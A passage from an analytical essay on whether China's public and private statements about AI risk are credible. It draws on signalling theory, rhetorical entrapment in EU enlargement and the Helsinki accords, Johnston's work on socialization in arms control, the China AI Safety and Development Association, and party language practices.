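A private assurance is sometimes less credible because no Chinese audience hears it, but leaders can also speak more frankly in private. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), the political scientists Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, in which the Soviet Union tried to force Western troops out of the city. They compared what Soviet officials said with the White House's assessments of how determined Moscow was. Private statements influenced those assessments more than public ones did, and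 actions influenced them most.

Public statements in the Berlin crisis were noisier than private ones, as expected when a leader addresses allies, enemies and his own citizens at once. On this evidence, American negotiators may learn more from private talks with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who has discussed the new AI dialogue with Bessent, than from Xi's speeches. But Katagiri and Min measured what Washington believed, not whether the Soviets were telling the truth. They also studied threats, and a government may judge a threat over Berlin differently from an admission that another government fears its own technology.

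*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) offers another reason to keep talks private. In its model, members of two groups play a stag hunt in each generation, except that a "bad" group always fights. Suppose a normal group gains 1 from mutual peace, gains 0.5 by attacking a peaceful opponent and loses 2 if the opponent attacks first. It should then keep the peace only if it thinks the other side is at least 80% likely to do the same.

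In each meeting, the older person can first send a private reassurance, which lowers the sender's own payoff. Normal groups send it only when they remember the other side, perhaps mistakenly, as hostile. If the reduction in payoff is too small, bad groups send the reassurance as well and it no longer reassures anyone, but if it is too large, nobody sends it. Between those extremes, reassurance prevents some conflicts from starting but doesn't shorten those that do start.

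The results change if there is even a small chance of a leak. If word gets out that a reassurance worked, both sides may trust each other from then on, but news of a failed one can lead to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend public pledges when audiences are ready to build on a single success, and private channels otherwise. The reassurances they study are costly, unlike Xi's speeches, and they find that costless ones are uninformative under their standard assumptions, but their warning about leaks still applies to the incident channel. If China privately reported an accident, Washington responded with sanctions and the story got out, Chinese officials might never report another.

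Fearon acknowledged that even in private, a speaker may stay honest to protect his reputation. Farrell and Gibbons left reputation out of their model, but the political scientist Anne Sartori made it central to *The Might of the Pen* (2002), which argues that diplomacy often works because a state caught bluffing finds it harder to convince others in later disputes. A state with a reputation for honesty can concede on issues it cares little about and be believed on those it cares about most.

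If a lie would gain China 2 now and getting caught would lose it 5 in later negotiations (both numbers are invented), lying is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 40%. Sartori was writing mainly about threats, which an opponent can test by refusing to back down. A statement that Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI is much harder to test, because no foreigner can establish what Xi fears. The chance of catching him in a lie is close to zero, so the risk to China's reputation gives foreigners little reason to believe him.

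A false denial of an AI accident is riskier, because other governments might have intelligence about the accident or an engineer might disclose it. Concern for its reputation should therefore make China more honest in the incident channel than in its speeches. But Berkowitz reported in September that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Unless China and the United States settle that, either government could keep quiet about an accident without breaking any promise.

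## How past words can be used to press a government into action

Other governments can hold China to a promise only if it is specific enough for critics to quote. Political scientists call it rhetorical entrapment when others use an actor's past public words to shame or pressure it into acting on them.

Frank Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap* (2001), describes how a government can be held to its past words. The government endorses a norm, perhaps only to look good. When it later wants to act against the norm, others quote its words back to it. If it openly refused to comply, it would lose standing in a group whose respect it needs, so it gives way, although it would still rather not. Schimmelfennig used the theory to explain why the European Union (EU) agreed to admit formerly communist countries when most of its members had reasons to keep them out.

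### The eastern enlargement of the European Union

When communist rule collapsed in 1989, the EU, then called the European Community, had twelve members. Only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early commitment to admit countries from the east. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland feared losing farm and regional subsidies, which made up about 80% of the budget. The applicants' economies were 3% as large as the EU's, but they had 44% as much productive land, so they would have claimed much of that money. France worried that the newcomers would side with Germany.

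The applicants had little to bargain with. Most of them did between 40% and 65% of their trade with the EU, but they accounted for no more than about 5% of the average member's external trade. The EU offered them association agreements, which opened its markets to most industrial goods but protected farming, textiles, coal and steel, the sectors where the applicants could compete. Schimmelfennig thinks self-interest and bargaining power explain events up to this point, but not why the EU later offered full membership.

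For decades, western European leaders had said they wanted to unite the whole continent. The Community's founding treaty, signed in the 1950s, let "any European state" apply to join. In 1980 François Mitterrand, who later became the best-known sceptic of enlargement as French president, called the existing Community "a second-best option" because it could not represent all of Europe. Leaders could say such things without having to act on them while Soviet power kept the eastern countries from applying. At a summit in Strasbourg in December 1989, Community leaders again promised to overcome Europe's divisions.

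The applicants and their supporters then quoted these promises. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, argued in 1990 that the EU could not call these countries part of Europe and then say its club was too exclusive for them. In 1991 Jacques Delors, head of the European Commission, the EU's executive, mocked governments that made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday. After France promised Hungary its support, the Hungarian prime minister, József Antall, said publicly that he trusted the French president's word. Those who quoted the promises could also have their own interests in mind. Thatcher's government probably hoped that a larger EU would be a looser one.

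The reluctant governments could have rejected the norm, but their own membership rested on it. They could have attacked their critics' credibility, but this was hard to do to Václav Havel, the former dissident who led first Czechoslovakia and then the Czech Republic. Or they could have argued that the norm didn't apply yet. France did insist that the EU deepen its own integration first, but Germany and the Commission wanted to do both. The EU's commitment grew in small steps:

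| Date | What the EU did |
|---|---|
| December 1991 | Signed the first association agreements, which described membership as the applicants' goal but not the EU's |
| June 1992 | Attached to its summit conclusions a Commission report that treated membership as an agreed goal |
| June 1993 | Declared that the associated countries "shall become members" |
| December 1995 | Asked the Commission to speed up its assessments of the applicants |
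| March 1998 | Began negotiations with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia |

An example with invented numbers shows why a government might make statements that later push it to act. Suppose France would lose 10 by admitting the newcomers and 4 in standing by openly opposing them. If it had to choose at once, it would oppose them. But its partners ask only for a friendly statement, which does France no harm now. France will agree if it sees less than a 40% chance of ever having to admit anyone, since 40% of 10 is 4. Each statement then makes a later refusal more embarrassing. If three statements each add 3 to the loss from refusing, that loss rises from 4 to 13, and France will do better to let the newcomers in.

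Schimmelfennig concedes that he cannot show directly that these governments changed their behaviour because they feared for their reputations. His main evidence is that nobody openly opposed enlargement, but governments may keep quiet for other reasons. Every member could still veto the final treaties, for instance, and the same governments went on fighting over minor trade concessions. One of Mitterrand's advisers did recall in his memoirs that the president felt morally awkward while resisting. Eight of the ten applicants joined in 2004, three years after the article appeared.

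### When quoting works

In *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, Krebs and Jackson (2007) treat this kind of argument as a form of coercion. They consider persuasion a poor explanation of how rhetoric works, partly because researchers have trouble showing that anyone was persuaded. In their model, the outcome depends only on whether a speaker can still give an answer that the audience will accept. He can dispute how his critics describe the issue, or accept the description and dispute what follows from it. Once he has no acceptable reply, he has to go along with his critics, whatever he believes.

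Together, the two accounts suggest that entrapment needs a clear promise, an audience whose approval the government values, critics who can speak, and wording that the government can't easily reinterpret. A clear promise alone isn't enough. Turkey's agreement with the Community in the early 1960s mentioned future membership, yet Turkey is still outside the EU. Opponents of its entry can say it falls short of the EU's democratic standards, an argument that was much harder to use against Havel's Czech Republic.

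The tactic suits applicants with little other leverage. Volodymyr Zelenskyy applied for Ukraine to join the EU five days after Russia invaded in 2022. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* describes how he invoked the EU's own rules and values to overcome obstacles. But the EU is an unusually favourable setting for this tactic because its members had built their shared institutions on the norm being invoked, and no comparable group exists for AI.

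Governments have also yielded to pressure over weapons, where they usually resist limits more strongly. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) studies the treaties that banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, some of which fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. The United States, Russia and China opposed both treaties, but the norms against these weapons spread quickly among other states.

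Britain at first wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions. It withdrew its older types in 2007 but defended a newer one, arguing that few of its bombs failed to explode. In doing so, officials accepted that the weapons should be judged by their harm to civilians. Investigators then found that weapons of the same type had left many unexploded bombs in southern Lebanon, and the officials lost their best argument. In May 2008, during the final treaty negotiations, Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up the remaining weapons. But Britain also had a free press, an active parliament and many allies who already supported a ban.

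Pressure can change the policy of a great power that stays outside a treaty, though the change may not last. In 2014, after years of argument with campaigners over civilian harm, Barack Obama's administration said it would follow almost all of the landmine ban. Donald Trump reversed the policy in 2020.

### What dissidents did with the Helsinki accords

The Soviet Union resembles China more closely, because its leaders also faced no free press or opposition party. In August 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act with the United States, Canada and nearly every country in Europe. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in exchange they agreed to a passage on human rights that no court could enforce.

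The next year the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents formed a group in Moscow to record how their government was breaking this promise. In Czechoslovakia, Havel and others cited the same accords in Charter 77, a public appeal to their government. Western diplomats raised the dissidents' cases at follow-up meetings, where Soviet officials had to listen.

At first the dissidents achieved little. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, and arrests had forced his group to disband by 1982. But the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in 2001 that the accords contributed to later political change in the communist states. As Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) summarize his view in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, governments tend to make empty commitments of this kind, but other people can use the pledges to put pressure on them.

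Economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms also helped end communist rule, so it is hard to say how much the accords contributed. If they did help, the effect took more than a decade and depended on citizens who were willing to go to prison and foreigners who kept asking about them.

### Why many promises change nothing

Schimmelfennig and Thomas studied cases in which the promised change eventually came. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui looked for a general pattern in data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They measured how much each government violated basic rights each year through murder, torture, disappearances or long detention without charge. They tested whether repression varied with how many of six major UN human rights treaties a state had ratified, and with its links to international non-governmental organizations (NGOs), measured by memberships.

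Their statistical model controlled for each state's past repression, income, trade, population and level of democracy, and further tests also controlled for civil war, international war and the age of the state. They found that ratifying treaties did not directly improve governments' behaviour and was sometimes associated with worse repression. But states with more links to international NGOs treated their people better.

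Guatemala, one of Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's examples, ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six by 1992, but violations there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Iraq had ratified five of the six by 1994, when Amnesty International described repression there as systematic. The treaties' committees collected information but had no power to punish anyone. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that ratification can even protect an abusive government by making it look respectable and harder to criticize.

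Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, start from the related finding that governments with very bad records ratify human rights treaties at about the same rate as governments with good records. Ratification therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, even though a treaty, unlike a speech, is legally binding. Most abusive governments evidently didn't expect anyone to hold them to their promises.

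The finding about NGOs fits the theory better, but it doesn't show that quoting a government's promises back to it works. Countries with many NGO links may be more open in ways that the measure of democracy misses, and that openness may itself reduce repression. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also argue that NGOs can press a government whether or not it has ratified a treaty. If so, a government's own promise may matter less than whether most other governments have accepted the norm.

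### Whether China's AI statements meet the conditions

Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" is not a clear promise, because a government could satisfy it by revising a document once a year. Xi and Biden's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is much easier to quote, and Xi's promise of 5,000 training places is clearer still.

Chinese officials can also reinterpret most of what their leaders have said. Suppose a foreign diplomat complained that leading Chinese companies had no published plan for dangerous models, although Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Officials could point to China's controls on chatbots, its labelling rules and its national safety framework, and reply that Chinese AI is already under control. The Chinese words for "safety" and "controllable" are broad enough to support that reading. Officials could also invoke other norms that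 China promotes, such as every country's right to develop, much as France invoked deeper integration.

Critics inside China are in a worse position than British campaigners were. In 2008 several hundred Chinese citizens published Charter 08, a call for democracy named after Havel's charter. They pointed out that Beijing had signed international human rights agreements and written respect for human rights into its constitution, but had done little about either. A court sentenced one of the organizers, the writer Liu Xiaobo, to eleven years in prison, and he was still serving that term when he fell fatally ill in 2017. China was much richer and better connected than the Soviet Union had been in 1976, which made it easier for Beijing to ignore foreign protests.

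AI is a less dangerous subject than democracy in China, and scientists such as Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen speak openly about its risks. But a scientist who warns that AI could escape human control is agreeing with Xi. One who said that the government had failed to act on Xi's words would be criticizing the leadership, and could expect censors to remove the remark and his employer to object. The state also controls the press, and since 2017 it has required foreign NGOs to register with the police. It therefore restricts the links with international NGOs that were associated with better behaviour in Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's data. Officials can quote their leaders more safely within the bureaucracy, but they do so for their own purposes and where foreigners cannot see them.

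Foreign critics can speak freely, but Beijing can easily dismiss them. An American official who accused China of neglecting AI safety would be speaking for a president who rejects global rules on AI and restricts chip sales to China. Beijing could respond by repeating Guo Jiakun's September 2026 complaint about "threat narratives". Like Havel, a critic from a country that has no large AI industry, or that buys Chinese models, would be harder to discredit.

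China best meets the condition of caring about an audience. Beijing wants standing at the UN and among developing countries, and open contempt for human control of AI would damage that standing. But the audience must also want to hold China to its words. Many developing countries care more about getting cheap models, training and computing power from China than about how its laboratories guard against runaway systems, and a government that depends on Chinese technology has little reason to embarrass its supplier. China has also refused to join the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, although much of the developing world supported them.

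China is not known to have changed its conduct because someone quoted its words on AI back at it. The closest thing to an attempt came in September 2026, when Bloomberg's reporter pressed Guo on biological weapons. Guo cited the new national safety framework, but China had published it the day before, so the question can't have prompted it. The lack of a success is only weak evidence against entrapment, which can take years. The EU took more than eight years to get from the Strasbourg summit to membership talks, and Xi first spoke publicly about losing control of AI only in July 2026.

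So far, people have used China's statements more in arguments with other governments than with Beijing. MIRI's list of Chinese quotations, for example, puts pressure on Western politicians who say that China would never cooperate. It may also make it harder for Beijing to refuse if Washington ever proposes an agreement to halt superhuman AI. Until someone makes a specific offer, Chinese officials can repeat that AI must stay under human control without having to accept or reject anything.

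## Whether taking part in AI safety forums changes what China wants

After years of meetings with foreigners who take a danger seriously, a government's officials might come to want something different, whereas a government trapped by its own words gives way while still wishing it could refuse. Political scientists call this change in what officials want socialization, in which a state comes to follow a group's norms through imitation, concern for status or persuasion. If socialization happened in AI, a Chinese warning that began as a courtesy to foreign guests could become policy.

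In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tested whether taking part in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000 changed what China wanted. He wanted to explain why states sometimes cooperate when doing so adds nothing to their power. China was a demanding test because its leaders had inherited from the Mao era a view of world politics as a struggle for power. Foot noted in a review that the book is really about the individuals and groups who work in these institutions, not whole states. For AI, the question is which Chinese scientists and officials the safety forums have changed, and whether those people can change policy at home.

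### Three ways a newcomer comes to follow the rules

| Process | What starts it | What changes | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicking | A newcomer doesn't know how to behave and copies the others | Procedures, offices and vocabulary | Copied methods that appear soon after the newcomer joins |
| Social influence | Other members praise or criticize the newcomer | Behaviour, but not beliefs | Concessions that follow criticism, while officials still object in private |
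| Persuasion | Officials hear new arguments or evidence | What officials want, or how they think the world works | Officials who keep to the norm when it is costly and nobody is watching |

All three can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a Chinese laboratory announces that it will never build an AI system that can copy itself. It may have taken the promise from foreign laboratories because it had no policy of its own (mimicking). It may have wanted foreign scientists to stop calling it reckless (social influence). Or its director may have become convinced that such a system would be dangerous. Only a convinced director is likely to keep the promise once a rival's self-copying system starts winning customers.

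In an article on persuasion and social influence, Johnston noted that some scholars had neglected socialization partly because changes in what people want are hard to observe. He also questioned the usual preference for small groups. Small groups strike bargains more easily, but if members care about status, a large group can give them more praise and blame.

### How China came to sign the nuclear test ban

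China joined the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, around 1980. According to Ambrosetti's (2010) French review of the book *Social States*, Chinese diplomats began by copying other delegations. They learned to prepare working papers and to make technical arguments where they might once have made speeches.

Copying had effects that nobody needed to intend. As the talks became faster and more complicated, the foreign ministry needed specialists to follow them. These specialists competed with the army and the nuclear weapons industry, and their technical knowledge helped them take the lead in coordinating policy between ministries. Many officials now had a professional stake in China staying in the talks, whatever they thought of disarmament. Gill and Medeiros report in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that in 1997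 the ministry set up a department solely for arms control.

Johnston's main example of social influence is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. China had joined earlier nuclear weapons treaties, covering places such as Antarctica and the seabed, but they hardly limited its own arsenal. The test ban did limit it, and China's military scientists had deep reservations about the treaty.

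China kept testing nuclear weapons throughout the negotiations on a test ban, which ran from January 1994 to August 1996. The United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped. France resumed testing in September 1995 but carried out its last test in January 1996, leaving China as the only country still testing. Developing countries, whose cause China claimed to champion, overwhelmingly supported a ban. In late 1995 China had to oppose a UN General Assembly resolution calling for an end to testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, lodged formal protests.

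China held its last announced nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The government said it was halting tests partly as "a response to the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". That explanation was a costless statement, but Gill and Medeiros also conclude that concern for China's image was a major factor in the decision. They add that Chinese leaders saw some possible long-term security gains.

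If side payments or threats explained China's signature, there would be no need for a theory of socialization, so Johnston looked for both. According to Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, Johnston found that other countries had offered side payments in some of his cases, but he didn't think they explained China's decisions.

Japan's aid policy makes this harder to accept for the test ban. After a Chinese test in May 1995, Japan suspended the grants in its aid to China, and in August it froze them for the rest of the year. Some analysts thought China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. After China signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating a new package of Japanese loans worth about $5.3 billion, and Japan later restored the grants. But China had tested again in July 1996, before Japan restored the grants. Only after that test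 did Japan consider cutting off loans as well, and it took no action. Money may have added to the pressure, but losing the grants didn't stop the July test.

Ambrosetti objects more generally that status and material power are hard to separate. A government with a good reputation may more easily attract investment, allies and customers. If Chinese leaders expected such benefits, their concern for China's image was partly a concern for its power.

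### Landmines and the limits of criticism

Johnston's other case of social influence concerns Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governs landmines. In 1996 governments revised it to require mines that would do less harm to civilians. China's army made money from selling mines and would bear the cost of new manufacturing standards. Chinese diplomats nonetheless looked for a compromise that would protect China's image as a responsible great power, and China accepted the revision. The compromise eased the burden on the army by letting states postpone some of the technical requirements for up to nine years, which China chose to do when it ratified in 1998.

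China refused to sign the complete ban on anti-personnel mines that other countries agreed in 1997, and it rejected foreign criticism of its human rights record. Johnston discusses both as counterexamples. Ambrosetti concludes from them that the effect of criticism depends on where it comes from. Campaigners helped drive the mine ban through a process outside the usual negotiations between governments, so Beijing found their disapproval easier to ignore. On this view, a complaint about AI from a regular UN meeting would trouble Chinese diplomats more than an open letter from activists.

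The evidence for persuasion is the weakest. Johnston argues that the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific, convinced Chinese officials that cooperation could make states in the region safer. Ambrosetti is doubtful because much of the evidence comes from official speeches and media coverage. China might also have valued the forum as a way to resist American pressure. Johnston did more than 120 interviews, but Chinese diplomats had good reason to tell a visiting American professor that they had come to favor cooperation.

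### Learning and tactical adaptation

Johnston distinguishes learning from tactical adaptation. A government learns when it changes its goals or its beliefs about how to reach them. It adapts when it changes its behaviour to suit new circumstances without changing its goals. If circumstances change again, a government that has only adapted will probably return to its earlier behaviour.

China reported to the UN register of conventional arms, in which states list the weapons they import and export, every year from its start in 1993. It stopped in 1998 and 1999 to protest the United States listing its arms sales to Taiwan. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, China cut back military visits and exchanges. Reporting and military exchanges look like concessions that Beijing could withdraw whenever it was angry.

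The halt in nuclear testing has lasted longer, though China has not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). Kimball, in *Revitalizing Diplomatic Efforts to Advance CTBT Entry into Force*, lists China and the United States among eight states whose failure to ratify keeps the treaty out of force. A senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, has claimed that China secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffled the shock waves. According to Small Wars Journal's *Testing “On An Equal Basis” or a Three-Way Arms Control Agreement* (2026), the test-ban organization denied this and said that the two tremors it recorded that day were far smaller than the nuclear tests its network can detect. Its data therefore do not support the claim, but they cannot rule out a test too small to detect.

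A tactical concession can still lead to lasting change. In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink describe a "spiral" with five stages. A government first represses its people, then denies that outsiders have any right to object. When pressure grows, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few prisoners. Its critics at home use their greater freedom to organize and find allies abroad, and the government starts to argue in terms of rights. In the fourth stage it accepts the norm as valid and writes it into law, and in the fifth it usually obeys that law. In the third stage, however, a frightened government may return to repression.

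In this model, a government can start out insincere and end up bound by institutions and habit. But the model relies on citizens who oppose their government, and the Chinese scientists who warn about AI mostly advise theirs. The arms-control cases are closer to China's situation, because the pressure came from specialists inside the state. A similar process in AI would begin with copying methods and building institutions, and would only later, if at all, influence the people who decide how fast to develop AI.

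### How AI safety ideas reached Chinese institutions

Since 2023, leading Chinese and Western scientists have met privately in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At their first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, they called for coordinated global action against uncontrolled AI development. In Beijing the following March, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. They met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025.

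Governments began setting up institutes to study and test advanced AI in November 2023, starting with Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how Chinese experts came to want one too. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the national institute.

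In February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, experts from several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. By using a network, China avoided choosing a single institution for that role.

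The association's launch document listed evaluation, research and standard setting as the work of AI safety institutes, largely the same functions Britain had given its own. But when France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, whereas the Chinese document, a month later, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". So the document did not simply copy the latest foreign institutes, which supports Singer and colleagues' view that some of the experts behind it are genuinely worried.

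The association was mainly for foreign audiences. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. As of June 2025, it had an English-only website, a telephone number at Tsinghua, and apparently no staff or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association did not test AI models, though some of its members did.

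The English version of the launch document calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for the most dangerous systems, whereas the Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) and mentions no thresholds. The difference may only reflect a translator's choice of words, but it matters because outsiders would need a threshold to check whether anyone had acted.

The association was somewhat more active by the second half of 2025. At the World AI Conference that July, it held panels on the risks of AI agents and on technical ways to verify international agreements. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, had also confirmed that the government backed it. AI Frontiers still found it short of resources. If Beijing has since funded testers of the association's own, that would be better evidence of domestic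 concern than holding more panels for foreign guests.

The most technical borrowing came the same month, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risks. The tests covered weapons, cyberattacks, deception and self-copying, among other dangers. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

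The laboratory ran tests with Inspect, software written by the British institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed that the dangers the laboratory studied and the methods it used had moved closer to British and American practice. Chinese testers had previously done little work on deception by AI systems or on biological and chemical weapons.

### Which process the evidence supports

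This is good evidence of mimicking, since the laboratory used Inspect, a foreign institute's software, and the association modelled itself partly on foreign institutes. But Inspect is free to download, and a laboratory that did not fear AI might use it to make its results comparable with everyone else's. The mimicking had also not spread far by June 2026, when Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had still not published safety frameworks.

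Concern for status probably explains much of the government's support for the association. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed it mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The association was launched in Paris with an English website, which fits this explanation. But China gave up more in 1996, when it agreed to stop nuclear tests that its military scientists wanted. Backing the association did not require any Chinese company to delay or change a model.

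Officials who had been persuaded would change their priorities, for instance by holding back a profitable model because it had failed a safety test. Leaders' statements contain hints of such a change. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary referred to "unprecedented risks" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi called for much the same measures in Shanghai fifteen months later. Singer and colleagues suggest that the experts around the association may be influencing leaders' thinking.

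They also proposed a test, which was to look at how seriously China's leaders discussed advanced AI risks at the World AI Conference in July 2025 and whether concrete commitments followed. Li Qiang's speech there was mostly general. In his speech a year later, Xi named loss of control but made no concrete commitment on it. So the leaders' language has moved towards the experts' concerns faster than their commitments have.

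Even the change in language may owe little to international forums. Chinese scientists were raising concerns about catastrophic risk by the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry published ethical norms that asked developers to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The body's chair, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, later signed two of the Dialogues' statements and became one of the association's leading figures. Xi used almost the same words in 2026, but they had appeared in a Chinese government document two years before either the Dialogues or the Bletchley summit.

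Yao, too, needed little persuading. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, he said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The forums may have attracted people who already agreed with one another. They could still have mattered by giving those people status, foreign allies and an example to cite when they asked for their own institute.

The government can also influence the experts. The association's launch document calls for action against the use of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups, three threats that the Chinese government had named in the same order in its 2023 initiative. Experts who represent China abroad may pass on Beijing's views as well as bring foreign ideas home.

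A government indifferent to catastrophic risk would still have reasons to attend AI safety forums. Its scientists would learn what foreign laboratories test for, and its diplomats could shape rules before they were settled. Fu Ying used the association's launch to defend the open release of AI models, a strength of Chinese companies. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had warned that open release could be catastrophic, and she countered that openness makes problems easier to find. Olson points out that Johnston studied how others changed China without examining China's influence on them.

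The experts' influence over the people who decide is also uncertain. Even in arms control, where the foreign ministry had built up its own specialists, the army had separate expertise and substantially influenced the ministry, according to a Carnegie Endowment study of Chinese nuclear policy that drew on interviews in Beijing in 1998. Those specialists were officials who prepared China's negotiating positions, whereas most of the association's experts are professors and laboratory directors, who can only advise.

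They have also had much less time. About seventeen years passed between China's arrival at the Conference on Disarmament and the opening of the ministry's arms-control department, while the association is less than two years old. The AI dialogue that China and the United States agreed to in September 2026 could speed up the process. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who has discussed it for China, is mainly responsible for economic policy. If his staff have to negotiate over which AI incidents each country must report, they will need people who understand the technology, just as China's diplomats once needed people who understood nuclear tests.

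## How official phrases limit what can be said later

Chinese officials have to write about AI in language that the party leadership has approved, whatever they believe about it. An official formulation, or tifa (提法), is a fixed phrase that the leadership expects officials and state media to repeat, such as "socialism with Chinese characteristics". If officials have to stay within these phrases, even one that leaders adopt for show may restrict what ministries and generals can argue ten years later.

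*Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (Schoenhals 1992) treats this control of wording as a form of state power. An essay by Robert Barnett, republished in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*, quotes from the book a saying among Chinese bureaucrats that if a formulation is off by one millimetre, the theory is off by a thousand kilometres. Schoenhals also wrote that leaders approve a phrase because they judge it "politically useful and clever". A leader may find a phrase useful without believing it, so approval alone is weak evidence of sincerity.

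### How a phrase becomes official

Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, describes how party leaders usually settle policy in documents that circulate only inside the system. They appoint a drafting team, tell it what they want and send the draft round for comment. A senior body, typically the Politburo, then approves the result. The report to a party congress, which meets every five years, attracts several thousand suggested changes over about a year.

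Drafters can spend a long time on a few words. A group that planned political reforms in the 1980s spent two days debating what to call them, even though it had already agreed on their content. It chose "building a socialist democracy". Phrases can also originate below the top leadership. When Xi called for a "world-class military" in 2016, the phrase very likely came from air force researchers, who had written about a "world-class air force" some years earlier.

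Once the leaders agree on a phrase, they publish it in speeches and party documents, and the party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, explains it. The newspaper's editorials carry the most authority, followed by articles signed "commentator". A slogan can circulate for some time before it becomes official. According to The China Story's *The Language of Discipline*, state media occasionally mentioned the "four types of consciousness" that party officials were supposed to strengthen, but the phrase became an official formulation only when the party's Central Committee confirmed it in October 2016.

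Officials then show their loyalty by repeating the phrase word for word, a practice known as biaotai (表态), or declaring one's position. Those who dislike the phrase can quietly leave it out. Promoting a rival phrase is riskier, and Wang notes that such open opposition has been extremely rare since Jiang Zemin led the party.

Even abbreviating an official phrase can get officials in trouble. In 2019 Zhang Zhiming, a department head at the Central Party School, the party's top training academy, explained why it was wrong to say that the party had changed "from a revolutionary party to a ruling party". Xi's two predecessors had both used this abbreviation. Zhang attributed the objection to Xi and claimed that officials who still used the abbreviation were violating party discipline.

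A phrase can also go out of use because a new document omits it. *Talk About a Revolution* (Schoenhals, 1993) gives an example from the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies within the party. In August 1966, the leadership published a programme called the Sixteen Points. A month later, Premier Zhou Enlai told the Red Guards, Mao's student militants, to stop speaking of a "black gang" and a "black line" because the Sixteen Points did not use those terms.

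### What opponents of a phrase can still do

When leaders put a phrase into an authoritative text, anyone can quote it safely. Officials who already wanted the policy can present their support for it as obedience, which helps protect them from rivals. Opponents can no longer say the phrase is wrong, so they have to argue that it means something else or that another approved phrase matters more.

Xi seems to have met this obstacle. In 2002 Jiang had declared development the party's "top priority" (第一要务). In three speeches in 2014, Xi tried slogans that gave security the same weight as development. But the Central Committee's 2015 communiqué and the next five-year plan kept development first, and few newspapers repeated his slogans. Xi himself used a version of Jiang's phrase in his report to the 2017 party congress.

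The leadership endorsed an "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全) in 2020. Wang counted 40 uses of this phrase in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. The 2022 congress report still included a slightly altered version of Jiang's phrase. So Xi, the most powerful Chinese leader in decades, took six years to change the party's stated priorities, and did so by adding to the old phrase without rejecting it.

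Wang infers the resistance from silence, since no leader is known to have admitted to it. Xi may instead have been experimenting. Wang also concedes that nobody could have detected the delay from public sources in 2014, because it became visible only when the phrase spread in 2020. Outsiders looking for similar resistance to Xi's words on AI may have to wait as long.

### Why a change says more than a repetition

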